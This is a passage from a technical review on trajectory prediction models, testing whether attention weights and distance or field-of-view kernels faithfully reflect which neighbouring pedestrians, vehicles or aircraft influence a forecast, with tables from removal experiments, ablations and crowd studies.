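| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
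| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.77 → 0.77 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 9.29 → 9.28 | 15.93 → 15.93 |
| PECNet | SportVU | 7.95 → 9.78 | 17.38 → 17.38 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.31 → 8.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.22 → 11.18 |

The architectures can therefore use neighbours, and they do when the data make them useful. (PECNet's final error probably stays the same on SportVU because it predicts the end point first and uses the neighbours only to fill in the path.) Even in basketball, the neighbours' influence varies between plays. In one play that Makansi and colleagues examined, the target's own past explained nearly everything. In another, a counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed more than the target's past did.

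The row for Social-STGCNN matters most for the dispute about kernels. Anyone can recompute its neighbour weights, but its best-of-several errors on ETH-UCY are the same to two decimals with or without neighbours. The neighbours do have some effect, since removing them worsened the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the path the person took, by 0.10. Makansi and colleagues' conclusion that the target's past is "the only feature used" is therefore slightly too strong for this model. Still, a large kernel weight probably explains very little about a path the model predicts.

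These results suggest that ETH-UCY is a poor benchmark for comparing the accuracy of different ways of weighting neighbours, because a model that ignores the neighbours predicts about as well. They don't show that pedestrians ignore each other. As Makansi and colleagues point out, a model may have failed to learn an influence that exists.

### Removing agents that people consider irrelevant

People can often say which other road users matter to a driver. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to label each 20-second scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The labellers marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in the car's place. An agent counted as causal if at least one labeller marked it, and 24% of causal agents were marked by only one. On average, 13%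 of the agents in a scene were causal.

Causal agents averaged 28.4 metres from the car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents, so distance is informative, but perhaps only weakly. Causal agents made up 13% of all agents. If they were all 28.4 metres away and every other agent were 52.5 metres away, which matches the overall average, inverse-distance weights would give them about 22% of the total weight. Real distances vary a lot, and a few causal agents very close to the car could raise that share considerably.

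Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents and ran six trained versions of three predictors: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. The middle column below gives the average absolute change in minADE per scene. The last column is for MultiPath++ only.

| Agents removed | Average change in minADE (m) | Scenes where the forecast improved |
|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 | 43.0% |
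| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 | 49.6% |
| All stationary agents | 0.089 | 51.0% |

Deleting agents that don't matter to the driver should not change a good forecast. But the error changed, up or down, by an average of 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. Because improvements in some scenes offset losses in others, MultiPath++'s average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. An unchanged average, like those in most rows of Makansi and colleagues' results, can hide such changes in individual scenes.

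The models did distinguish causal from non-causal agents to some extent. Removing causal agents changed the error almost three times as much as removing the same number of non-causal ones.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a predictor may react to parked cars that no driver would care about because it uses them to work out where the road runs, even though it also receives a map. In one scene, after they removed the non-causal agents, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road. They also suspect that nearly empty scenes are too rare in the training data. If the explanation about parked cars is right, an attention map with a thick line to a parked car could look absurd and still be faithful to the model.

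The labels are open to criticism because Roelofs and colleagues told the labellers not to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, only the nearest had to count as causal. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that this misses indirect effects, and that agents who are irrelevant individually may matter together. They used a crowd simulator, which can replay a scene without a given pedestrian to show how the others would have moved. Removing more than two "non-causal" neighbours often changed the simulated target's path. Removing all the non-causal agents from a real scene might therefore have changed the true path too, so some of the models' reaction could be correct.

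Using labels from the simulator, Rahimi and colleagues found that recent predictors were already partly resistant to the removal of non-causal agents but still had trouble with influence that passes through a third person. Real pedestrians may not follow the rules that govern the simulated ones.

### Neighbours that make the forecast worse

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) calculated a Shapley value for each surrounding agent in five newer driving predictors. They tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR, EDA and BeTop on Waymo. BeTop forecasts two interacting agents jointly, and the others forecast one target at a time. Jost and colleagues call an agent a Super Agent in scenes where it improved the forecast's negative log-likelihood, and a Confounding Agent in scenes where the agent worsened it.

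Their insertion test starts with no surrounding agents and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, the error first fell, then rose as the Confounding Agents were added. The table gives the minADE with no surrounding agents, with only the Super Agents, and with all agents. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the Super Agents' benefit that is lost when the rest are added.

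| Predictor | No surrounding agents | Only Super Agents | All agents | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |
| MTR | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |

All five predictors did worse without surrounding agents, by 6% for QEANet and by 24% to 28% for the three Waymo models. Part of this drop may occur because empty scenes are unlike the training data, but the result is still very different from the pedestrian results of 2021. Jost and colleagues write that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel. That fits QEANet, but not MTR or EDA, where the Confounding Agents did almost no harm on this measure.

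Identifying the Super Agents requires knowing the path the target really took. Even if every neighbour nudged the forecast at random, some nudges would go in the right direction, and keeping only those neighbours would lower the error. The middle column therefore doesn't show what a better way of weighting neighbours could achieve.

Comparing training runs gives a better idea of how much is chance. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starts. Each network was consistent when they repeated its forecasts, with most agents either helping every time or hurting every time. Between networks, agreement about which agents helped was close to what random guessing would produce. (Five coin flips all come out the same one time in 16.)

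This complicates any explanation that claims to show which agents matter in a scene. If the five networks rely on different neighbours, a faithful attention map must differ between networks, and a kernel's weights, which are the same in all five, could not be faithful to them all. However, the agreement test records only whether an agent helped or hurt. A neighbour could have a large effect in every network, helping in some and hurting in others, and a large kernel weight would then match the size of its effect in all five. Jost and colleagues did not measure attention coefficients, so it is unknown whether those follow the differences between runs.

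Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's Shapley values with the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and non-causal agents were at chance. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritise the agents that matter. However, this comparison counts how often an agent helps, not how much, and their own removal test suggests otherwise. Removing the causal agents changed MTR's error by 61.7%, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal agents. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. Both models respond far more to the agents that people consider relevant, even if the response doesn't reliably improve the forecast.

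As a possible remedy, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck. This is a module that compresses what the network knows about the surrounding agents, given what it knows about the target. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y; T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1; T \mid X_2)$$

where $X_1$ is the information about surrounding agents, $X_2$ the target's own, $T$ the compressed version of $X_1$, and $Y$ the future path. The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the path, and the second penalises keeping anything else. A larger $\beta$ means stronger compression.

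The minADE improved from 0.673 to 0.664 for MTR, from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, and from 1.053 to 1.042 for QEANet. QEANet also improved with no surrounding agents, so its gain did not come from using them better. The minADE worsened from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop.

MTR's response to the removal of non-causal agents fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, but its response to the removal of causal agents also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1%. Much of the effect seems to be that other agents had less influence in general. There was some selectivity, since the average benefit from causal agents that helped all five MTR networks grew about sixfold. But which causal agents helped still varied between networks.

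### Attention maps from single scenes

Many papers on attention models present attention maps from a few scenes as explanations, without removing individual agents. The pedestrian predictor in *VISTA* (Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2025) computes attention between all the people in a scene at each step of the forecast. In one scene, pedestrians 1 and 3 walk close together and have large attention weights for each other, which the paper interprets as a sign that they are a group. Pedestrian 0 has a large weight for pedestrian 2, which the paper attributes to 2's speed. In a denser crowd, pedestrian 1's attention shifts over time to pedestrian 10, supposedly the only person on a collision course with 1. Da Silva Martins and colleagues conclude that the maps offer "unprecedented transparency into model decisions".

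The evidence does suggest that the attention block as a whole is useful. Adding it lowered the minADE on the Stanford Drone Dataset from 8.55 to 8.12 pixels and the rate of predicted collisions from 4.28% to 2.10%. The drop in collisions shows that neighbours can matter in ways that displacement errors barely capture. But we can't tell from this test whether pedestrian 2 affected the forecast for pedestrian 0.

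Removing whole blocks from a network can also mislead in the same way as removing one of two friends. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, deleted attention layers from a network that forecasts traffic at road sensors, then retrained it. The network was at least as accurate as before with either one of its two attention layers deleted, but much less accurate with both deleted.

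*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) interprets attention maps for two scenes near Incheon airport in South Korea. An aircraft attends mostly to itself in the first of the network's three layers, then to others in the later layers, often ones due to land at about the same time. One aircraft attends strongly to another, ABL748, although the two are not next to each other in the landing order. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may be accounting for uncertainty about ABL748's detour.

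That may be true, but it illustrates the weakness of the method, which is that a reader with enough imagination can find a sensible explanation for almost any map after seeing it. The reader can take attention to a companion as evidence of a group, attention to someone approaching as collision avoidance, and attention to an unexpected aircraft as anticipation of a detour. Case studies like these can show that a map is plausible or expose one that makes no sense, but they cannot show that the forecast depends on the neighbours with the thick lines, or how often the maps look less convincing in scenes that the paper leaves out. *TPK* (2025), which combines attention with a rule-based score, likewise calls its attention scores "human-understandable", which is different from being faithful.

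Kim and colleagues, more cautious than most, say that more extensive validation is necessary and propose comparing the attention scores with the eye movements of air traffic controllers. This would test whether the model attends to the same aircraft as an expert. One could test whether the scores are faithful by deleting ABL748 and measuring how many seconds the other aircraft's predicted landing time changes.

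### Comparing attention with the effect of removal

At least one study has systematically tested the effect of removing agents from a trajectory predictor. In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) trained LaneGCN, a driving predictor with two layers of interaction between agents, and ran it on 2,000 scenes. They removed agents one at a time, measured how far the self-driving car's forecast moved and how much its error changed, and correlated both with the removed agent's "attention value".

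| Agent removed | Correlation with the shift in the forecast | Correlation with the change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention value | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Second highest | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Third highest | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the paper, which prints 0.228, 0.116 and 0.044 as the correlations with the change in error. Those numbers are the squares of the correlations with the shift in the forecast, and the numbers printed as squares fit the other column in the same way, so two columns must have been swapped.

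Hazard and colleagues consider the result a success. The correlations with the shift are clearly positive but modest. Even for the agent with the highest value, attention accounts for about 23% of the variation in how far the forecast moves. The link with the error is much weaker, which makes sense because a neighbour can move a forecast towards the true path or away from it.

Hazard and colleagues' "attention value", however, is the length of a neighbour's message, not an attention coefficient. LaneGCN's interaction layer has no softmax and adds up one message per neighbour. Message length is closer to the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for language models. The result therefore supports using message sizes as a rough guide but provides little evidence about softmax weights.

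The correlations also compare different scenes, and show that removing the top agent tends to matter more in scenes where its message is larger. They don't directly test whether the neighbours within one scene are in the right order, which is what a person looking at a single map wants to know.

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, tested softmax attention coefficients in a driving predictor whose graph includes lanes as well as road users. They compared the high-attention edges with those selected by *GNNExplainer*. Removing the high-attention edges changed the forecast in 57% of cases, while removing the *GNNExplainer* edges changed it in 47%. But the high-attention edges made up about 36% of the graph and the *GNNExplainer* edges only 19%, so the higher score for attention may just reflect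 the removal of more edges.

Both methods did badly on the opposite test, which keeps the selected edges and removes all the others. By the paper's formula, the forecast changed in 96% of cases for attention and 97% for *GNNExplainer*, while a good explanation would score close to zero. All these percentages depend on how far a path must shift to count as changed. The edges that attention selects apparently matter fairly often but are almost never enough to reproduce the forecast.

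There is also an oddity in the attention formula as printed. It applies LeakyReLU to the two agents' features separately before adding up their parts of the score:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_1^{T}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{W}z_i) + \mathbf{a}_2^{T}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{W}z_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the encoded features of the receiver and the neighbour. The receiver's part cancels in the softmax, so if the code matches the formula, two vehicles with the same neighbours give them identical coefficients, whatever the vehicles themselves are doing.

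No published study appears to have tested whether softmax coefficients or kernel weights correlate with how far a trajectory predictor's forecast shifts when an agent is removed. The experiment would be easy to run. For Social-STGCNN, it would involve removing each neighbour in turn, measuring how far the forecast shifts, and checking whether removing nearer neighbours shifts it further. Basketball data would suit this test better than ETH-UCY, where the shifts may be too small to rank.

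## Accuracy tests of distance and field-of-view kernels

Designers of kernel models seldom remove agents to find out what a forecast depends on. Instead, they compare accuracy by training a predictor with different kernels and keeping the one with the lowest error. The published comparisons don't show that the most accurate kernel describes how people influence each other. If inverse distance forecasts best, for example, it doesn't follow that the nearest people matter most. Kernels that rank neighbours' importance completely differently have produced similar errors, and so has a model with no links between people.

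### Five sets of weights in Social-STGCNN

Mohamed and colleagues trained Social-STGCNN with four kernels and with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter applied the same equal-weights check to attention in text models. The errors below are in metres, for the best of 20 sampled paths, averaged over the five ETH and UCY scenes.

| Kernel | Gives most weight to | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance, with zero for identical positions | the nearest | 0.44 | 0.75 |
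| Inverse distance, with a constant added to the distance | the nearest | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Exponential | the nearest | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Plain distance | the farthest | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | nobody | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Inverse distance beats equal weights by 5 centimetres in ADE and 4 in FDE when forecasting 4.8 seconds of walking. The other results in the table do not fit well with the idea that it does better because nearer people matter more. The exponential kernel also gives nearer people more weight, but it has the highest ADE in the table and the same FDE as plain distance, which gives the most weight to the farthest people. Equal weights have a lower FDE than every kernel except inverse distance.

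The exponential kernel may have performed worse because of its range rather than its shape, and a wider exponential might have done better. It falls to 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.007 at 5 metres, so it gives little weight to anyone beyond arm's reach. The adjustable constant in the printed formula divides the whole exponential, which scales all the weights without changing how quickly they fall with distance.

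The differences between kernels are also about as large as those from changes that have nothing to do with neighbours. The winning model has five convolutional layers after the graph layer, which extend the paths into the future. Its errors rise from 0.44/0.75 to 0.47/0.84 with three of these layers, and to 0.48/0.87 with seven. Mohamed and colleagues give one result for each version and no spread over training runs. The winner's 0.44/0.75 is also their main reported result on the test scenes, so they seem to have picked the kernel on the same data they used to report its accuracy, which favours runs that did well by chance.

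The result for equal weights is surprisingly good, given the formula. If every kernel value is 1, each of $N$ pedestrians has a total of $N$, counting the self-loop, and symmetric normalisation gives every pair the same weight:

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N \cdot N}} = \frac{1}{N}$$

Every pedestrian's node then receives the same average of everybody's features. Each person's own movement presumably reaches the forecast by a route that bypasses the kernel, because a model relying on this average alone would predict the same movement for people walking in opposite directions and could hardly come within half a metre of their true paths. Such a route would fit the finding by Makansi and colleagues that deleting all the neighbours leaves this model's displacement errors unchanged.

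### Positions or movements

Two of the five rows should be nearly identical. One kernel makes an exception for a distance of zero, while the kernel in the second row adds a constant, $\epsilon$, to every distance, which Mohamed and colleagues describe as a safeguard for numerical stability. Two people can't stand in exactly the same place, so unless $\epsilon$ is large, the two kernels should give almost the same weights in any recorded scene. But the errors are 0.48/0.88 for the kernel with $\epsilon$ and 0.44/0.75 for the other.

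This could be due to chance. If so, two training runs of practically the same model can differ by 4 centimetres in ADE and 13 centimetres in FDE, and the advantage of inverse distance over equal weights could easily be due to chance too.

Another possibility is that the trained model compares people's movements since the previous frame instead of their positions. The published formula uses the distance between two nodes and defines a node by the person's observed location. If the software uses movements, the exception for zero matters a great deal. Two people standing still have identical movements, so the first kernel gives them no weight for each other, while the second gives them an enormous weight, $1/\epsilon$.

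Two later papers describe the kernel this way. *Higher-order Relational Reasoning for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2024) calls it velocity-based and objects that it ignores the distance between people. *Disentangled Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Network for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Bae and Jeon, 2021) says that the graph uses only the relative displacement between pedestrians, although one of its captions describes strong weights between people who are close together. Both teams used the released model or its settings, so their descriptions are some evidence, but not proof.

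The two readings give opposite answers in the scene with three neighbours. If everyone walks at 1.25 metres per second, or 0.5 metres per frame, the pedestrian, A and B have identical movements, and C's differs from theirs by 1 metre.

| Neighbour | Weight from positions | Weight from movements | Weight from movements if A walks 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 m ahead | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
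| B, 2 m behind | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C, 4 m ahead, oncoming | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A kernel on movements assigns zero weight to people who move exactly like the pedestrian, but almost all the weight to those who move nearly the same way. Because these weights depend on movement rather than distance, explaining the model's forecast by pointing to the nearest person would misdescribe how the model works.

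### Choosing neighbours by view and direction

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado tested four ways of choosing neighbours, each with two kernels for weighting them, on ETH and UCY. Their distance limit of 5 metres comes from studies of real crowds. The best of the eight combinations chooses neighbours by field of view and weights them by inverse distance. The table compares it with the same field-of-view rule using an exponential kernel, and with older predictors. The errors for STGAT are from Bae and Jeon, and those for SR-LSTM are from Mohamed and colleagues.

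| Predictor | How it weights neighbours | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| View rule | inverse distance | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| View rule | exponential | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Social-STGCNN | inverse distance | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| STGAT | attention | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Social-BiGAT | attention | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| SR-LSTM | learned weighting | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Changing the kernel under the same view rule raises ADE by 8 centimetres and FDE by 15. Adding the view rule to Social-STGCNN lowers ADE by 1 centimetre and FDE by 2. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado give no spread over training runs, and the best of eight results is likely to be a lucky one. If all eight combinations were equally good and each ADE varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the lowest would on average be 1.4 centimetres below their mean.

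The advantage over attention is clearest against Social-BiGAT. STGAT, the other attention model that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado criticise, has the same ADE as their best model and a higher FDE. SR-LSTM, a recurrent predictor with a learned weighting of neighbours, comes within 2 centimetres of their ADE with one forecast per person, while most of the other models make 20. The table can't show whether a kernel beats attention, because the models also differ in much more than their neighbour weights. For example, Social-BiGAT and STGAT encode paths with recurrent networks, while Social-STGCNN uses convolutions.

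### Checking the rules by hand

The printed view rule, as the scene with three neighbours showed, keeps B and drops C. A test of the field of view needs the direction from the pedestrian to the neighbour. With $v_i$ for the pedestrian's velocity and $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the two positions, the angle $\theta$ between the pedestrian's heading and the line to the neighbour satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\|v_i\|\,\|x_j - x_i\|}$$

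The cosine is 1 for A and C, who are directly ahead, and −1 for B. Any sensible limit on the angle keeps A and C and drops B.

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's rule for people who are approaching each other has a similar problem. Two people approach when the distance between them shrinks, and that distance changes at the rate

$$\frac{(x_j - x_i)\cdot(v_j - v_i)}{\|x_j - x_i\|}$$

The rate is −2.5 metres per second for C, because the two walk towards each other at 1.25 metres per second each, and zero for A and B. A rule for approaching pairs should therefore keep only C. The printed rule selects pairs that are moving apart, contrary to the accompanying text, so it drops C.

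| Neighbour | View rule as printed | True view test | True approach test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The weights in the table are inverse distances, divided by their total over the neighbours that each rule keeps.

The mistakes in the printed formulas may be only typographical, with the code implementing the rules described in the text. The reported accuracy would then apply to those rules. If the code instead matches the printed formulas, the most accurate model in the comparison takes account of people walking in the same direction as the pedestrian, whether or not the pedestrian can see them. This could still improve forecasts, because a companion's path is a good clue to one's own, and Mohamed and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of pedestrians tend to walk in groups. But the low error would not be evidence for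 the field of view, the psychological idea behind the rule.

Readable formulas need to be checked against the weights. This isn't possible for attention, because an attention layer has no stated rule to check.

### Kernels that look for collisions

Kim and colleagues replaced distance with a prediction of where two people will collide. Their kernel extends each person's last movement into a half-line and finds the point $z_{ij}$ where the two half-lines cross. The weight is

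$$k_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{ij}\,\big(\|z_{ij} - x_i\| + \|z_{ij} - x_j\|\big)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two people. If the half-lines don't cross, the weight is zero. Inside Social-STGCNN, this kernel gave errors of 0.39/0.61, and a version without $d_{ij}$ gave 0.43/0.71. The comparison figures, 0.44/0.75 for the original kernel and 0.49/0.79 for no weights, match those from 2020 to the centimetre, so Kim and colleagues may have copied them instead of training those versions again.

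The improvement is the largest that any of these kernels achieved in Social-STGCNN, but the formula still produces odd weights because it does not account for time. Suppose two people walk at the same speed on paths that cross at a right angle. If both are 5.5 metres from the crossing point, they will collide, and the weight is 0.012. If one is 1 metre away and the other is 10 metres away, the first will have passed well before the second arrives, but the weight is still 0.009.

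The kernel does worse on head-on encounters. If C walks towards the pedestrian along the same line, the half-lines overlap and have no single crossing point. If C's line runs parallel to the pedestrian's and 30 centimetres to one side, the half-lines never cross, so C gets a weight of zero even though the two would bump shoulders. Kim and colleagues leave some details of the kernel to a supplement, so their software may handle these cases separately.

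Two friends walking side by side also get zero weight for each other. The view rule as printed does the opposite, keeping people with the same heading and dropping people coming the other way. *Res-GCNN* (2020), another extension of Social-STGCNN's kernel, corrects the weight for distance, speed and direction, and multiplies it by a constant above one for some people moving in the opposite direction. These designs can't all be right about whom pedestrians respond to, so an accurate forecast is poor evidence for the theory built into the model's kernel.

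Kim and colleagues' complete model adds a way for influence to pass through several people, and brings the average to 0.39/0.59. More than half of its gain in FDE over Social-STGCNN comes from HOTEL, one of the five scenes, where the error falls from 0.85 to 0.40. On that scene, the best of the original Social-STGCNN's 20 samples is less accurate than a single straight-line prediction (0.49/0.85 against 0.39/0.72). The large gain there may therefore come from fixing a fault in Social-STGCNN rather than from modelling neighbours' influence better.

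### A predictor without links

Bae and Jeon built a predictor on the same principles as Social-STGCNN and trained it with and without its graph. Their kernel sorts neighbours into bands by distance, with boundaries at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. All neighbours within a band have the same weight before normalisation, and each band has its own parameter matrix, so training determines what each band contributes. If the boundaries are in metres, A falls in the third band, B in the fourth, and C just beyond the last boundary. A second graph sorts neighbours by relative displacement in the same way.

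| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Distance graph, without bands | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Displacement graph, without bands | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Both graphs, without bands | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Both graphs, with bands | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| The same, deleting 80% of links at random in training | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a correction from each person's own path | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| No graph, with the correction | 0.38 | 0.72 |

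The network in the first row treats every pedestrian as if they were alone, yet it has a lower ADE than Social-STGCNN and than Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's best model, and its FDE is within a centimetre of both. A kernel model can therefore match those errors without using neighbours, so matching them is not evidence that its weights are good.

The graph does lower the finished model's errors, from 0.38/0.72 to 0.34/0.58. But distance and displacement do almost equally well on their own, and deleting most of the links during training reduces the errors more than either of them. Bae and Jeon delete the links to stop the model from memorising a small dataset. Adding bands out to 16 made no real difference to the distance version's errors, which went from 0.39/0.69 to 0.38/0.70.

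Their results also give a rough idea of the noise. When they deleted 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the links, the FDE was 0.67, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.66 metres. There is no obvious reason for 60% to be worse than both 50% and 70%, so chance may well shift these figures by 2 or 3 centimetres, which is at least as large as the gain from Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's view rule.

HOTEL again accounts for most of the finished model's FDE gain over Social-STGCNN (about 64%). Bae and Jeon describe this scene as containing only a few people.

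Newer backbones have much lower errors on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues added their module to several predictors, and by 2024 the lowest average error in their comparison was 0.20/0.30, less than half of Social-STGCNN's. This was for SocialVAE, which already had 0.21/0.33 without the module. A version of SGCN, the predictor with sparse attention, improved from 0.22/0.38 to 0.21/0.36. The module thus reduced errors by 1 to 3 centimetres in these stronger models, compared with 5 and 16 centimetres in Social-STGCNN. A kernel's success in a backbone from 2020 is therefore weak evidence of what it would add to a recent one.

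### Kernels and attention in the same backbone

In *MTP-GO*, Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023) came close to replacing a kernel with attention while keeping the same backbone. Their model forecasts five seconds of traffic on German highways and roundabouts, and they trained it with four kinds of graph layer. They scored only the model's most probable path, which is stricter than best-of-20 scoring.

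All four layers use a distance kernel whose width, $\sigma_e$, the model learns in training:

$$k_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{d_{ij}}{\sigma_e}\right)^2\right)$$

Two of the layers, GCN and GraphConv, multiply messages by this kernel. GCN uses the same symmetric normalisation as Social-STGCNN, while GraphConv divides by the number of neighbours. The other two, GAT and GAT+, compute attention with the GATv2 formula and take the kernel value as an extra input to the score. The experiment therefore compares kernel weighting with attention that also uses the kernel, so it can't show how attention would perform without distance.

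The layers also differ in how they treat an agent's own features. GCN and GAT process them with the same parameters as the neighbours' features. GraphConv and GAT+ give them separate parameters. These are the errors on roundabouts in metres, with one attention head:

| Agent's own features | Kernel weights, ADE / FDE | Attention, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters as the neighbours | 1.86 / 5.68 (GCN) | 1.36 / 4.12 (GAT) |
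| Separate parameters | 1.03 / 3.28 (GraphConv) | 0.97 / 3.05 (GAT+) |

Attention reduces the error with or without separate parameters, but adding separate parameters reduces it more. They account for most of the improvement from GCN to GAT+, which nearly halves the error. Between GraphConv and GAT+, which both have separate parameters, attention lowers ADE by only 6 centimetres and FDE by 23. On highways, these two layers are almost level, with ADE/FDE of 0.29/0.97 for GraphConv and 0.29/0.94 for GAT+.

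Unlike the pedestrian studies, this one lets us estimate whether such gaps are due to chance. Westny and colleagues trained the GAT+ version ten times and found an average ADE of 0.99, with a 95% interval of ±0.02, and an average FDE of 3.10 ± 0.05. This implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 3 centimetres in ADE and 7 in FDE. If GraphConv varies as much, the 6-centimetre gap could be chance, but the 23-centimetre gap probably is not.

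They also removed the graph. On roundabouts, this raised the errors to 1.13/3.64, so neighbours clearly help when the layer handles them well. However, GCN and GAT did worse than no graph, although both could in principle have ignored the neighbours. A very small $\sigma_e$ makes every kernel value between different vehicles practically zero, which turns GCN into an ordinary layer that uses only the vehicle's own features. Training did not reach that solution, much as the attention networks that Mustafa and Burkholz tested failed to switch off useless neighbours.

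Without the kernel values, GCN's ADE rose from 0.29 to 0.86 on highways and from 1.86 to 5.61 on roundabouts. Westny and colleagues take this as a sign that distance is highly informative, since a vehicle on the far side of a roundabout may not matter. A more mechanical explanation is that their graph links every vehicle to every other, so equal weights in a GCN layer give each vehicle the same average, as in the calculation for Social-STGCNN. The network then can't tell one vehicle's history from another's. Any weights that favour the vehicle itself would recover much of the lost accuracy, whether or not they rank its neighbours correctly.

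The position of the graph layers also matters for explanation. One set processes the three observed seconds, and another is used at every forecast step. Removing the first set left the errors on roundabouts practically unchanged, at 0.98/3.05, while removing the second raised them to 1.07/3.40. A map of the neighbour weights during the observed seconds, which is what most papers would show, would therefore explain little about this model's accuracy.

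## Observations of how people respond to their neighbours

An accurate forecast doesn't show that a kernel favours the people who influence a real pedestrian. To find out who influences a pedestrian, psychologists have put volunteers in crowds, changed how some of the other walkers moved, and measured how the volunteers' paths changed. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado took their 5-metre limit and the idea of exponential decay from one such study. The volunteers in that study were following a group, though, and had no oncoming walkers to avoid.

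### Walking with a virtual crowd

In *Local interactions underlying collective motion in human crowds*, Rio, Dachner and Warren (2018) asked volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets to stay together with a crowd of virtual people. Twelve of these neighbours started in front of the volunteer, five about 1.5 metres away and seven about 3.5 metres away. A few seconds into most trials, some of the twelve turned 10 degrees to one side or changed speed by 0.3 metres per second. Ten volunteers took part in each of three experiments.

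In the first experiment, volunteers changed their direction or speed in proportion to the number of neighbours who changed theirs. A weighted average of the neighbours would produce this pattern. In the second, neighbours at 1.5 metres had more effect than those at 3.5 metres. In the third, there was no overall difference in effect between neighbours straight ahead and those off to one side, although volunteers responded less when distant neighbours at the edges turned.

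Rio and colleagues also tracked groups of 16 and 20 real people who walked around a hall, veering at random but staying together. They compared the heading of the person nearest the middle with everyone else's. Headings differed by 15 to 25 degrees within 2 metres, and by 30 to 40 degrees at 3 to 4 metres. From these differences they derived a curve for the strength of influence at a distance of $d$ metres:

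$$w(d) = \frac{9.2}{e^{1.3d} + 9.2}$$

The table compares this curve with the two kernels that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado tested. Each column is scaled to equal 1 at a distance of 1 metre.

| Distance | Curve from the real groups | Inverse distance | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.16 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 1 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 m | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 m | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
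| 4 m | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 m | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Neither kernel matches the curve. Inverse distance gives far too much weight to people 4 or 5 metres away, where the exponential kernel is about right. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado still got their best average result with inverse distance, although the exponential kernel performed best in two of the five scenes.

### How firm the 5 metres are

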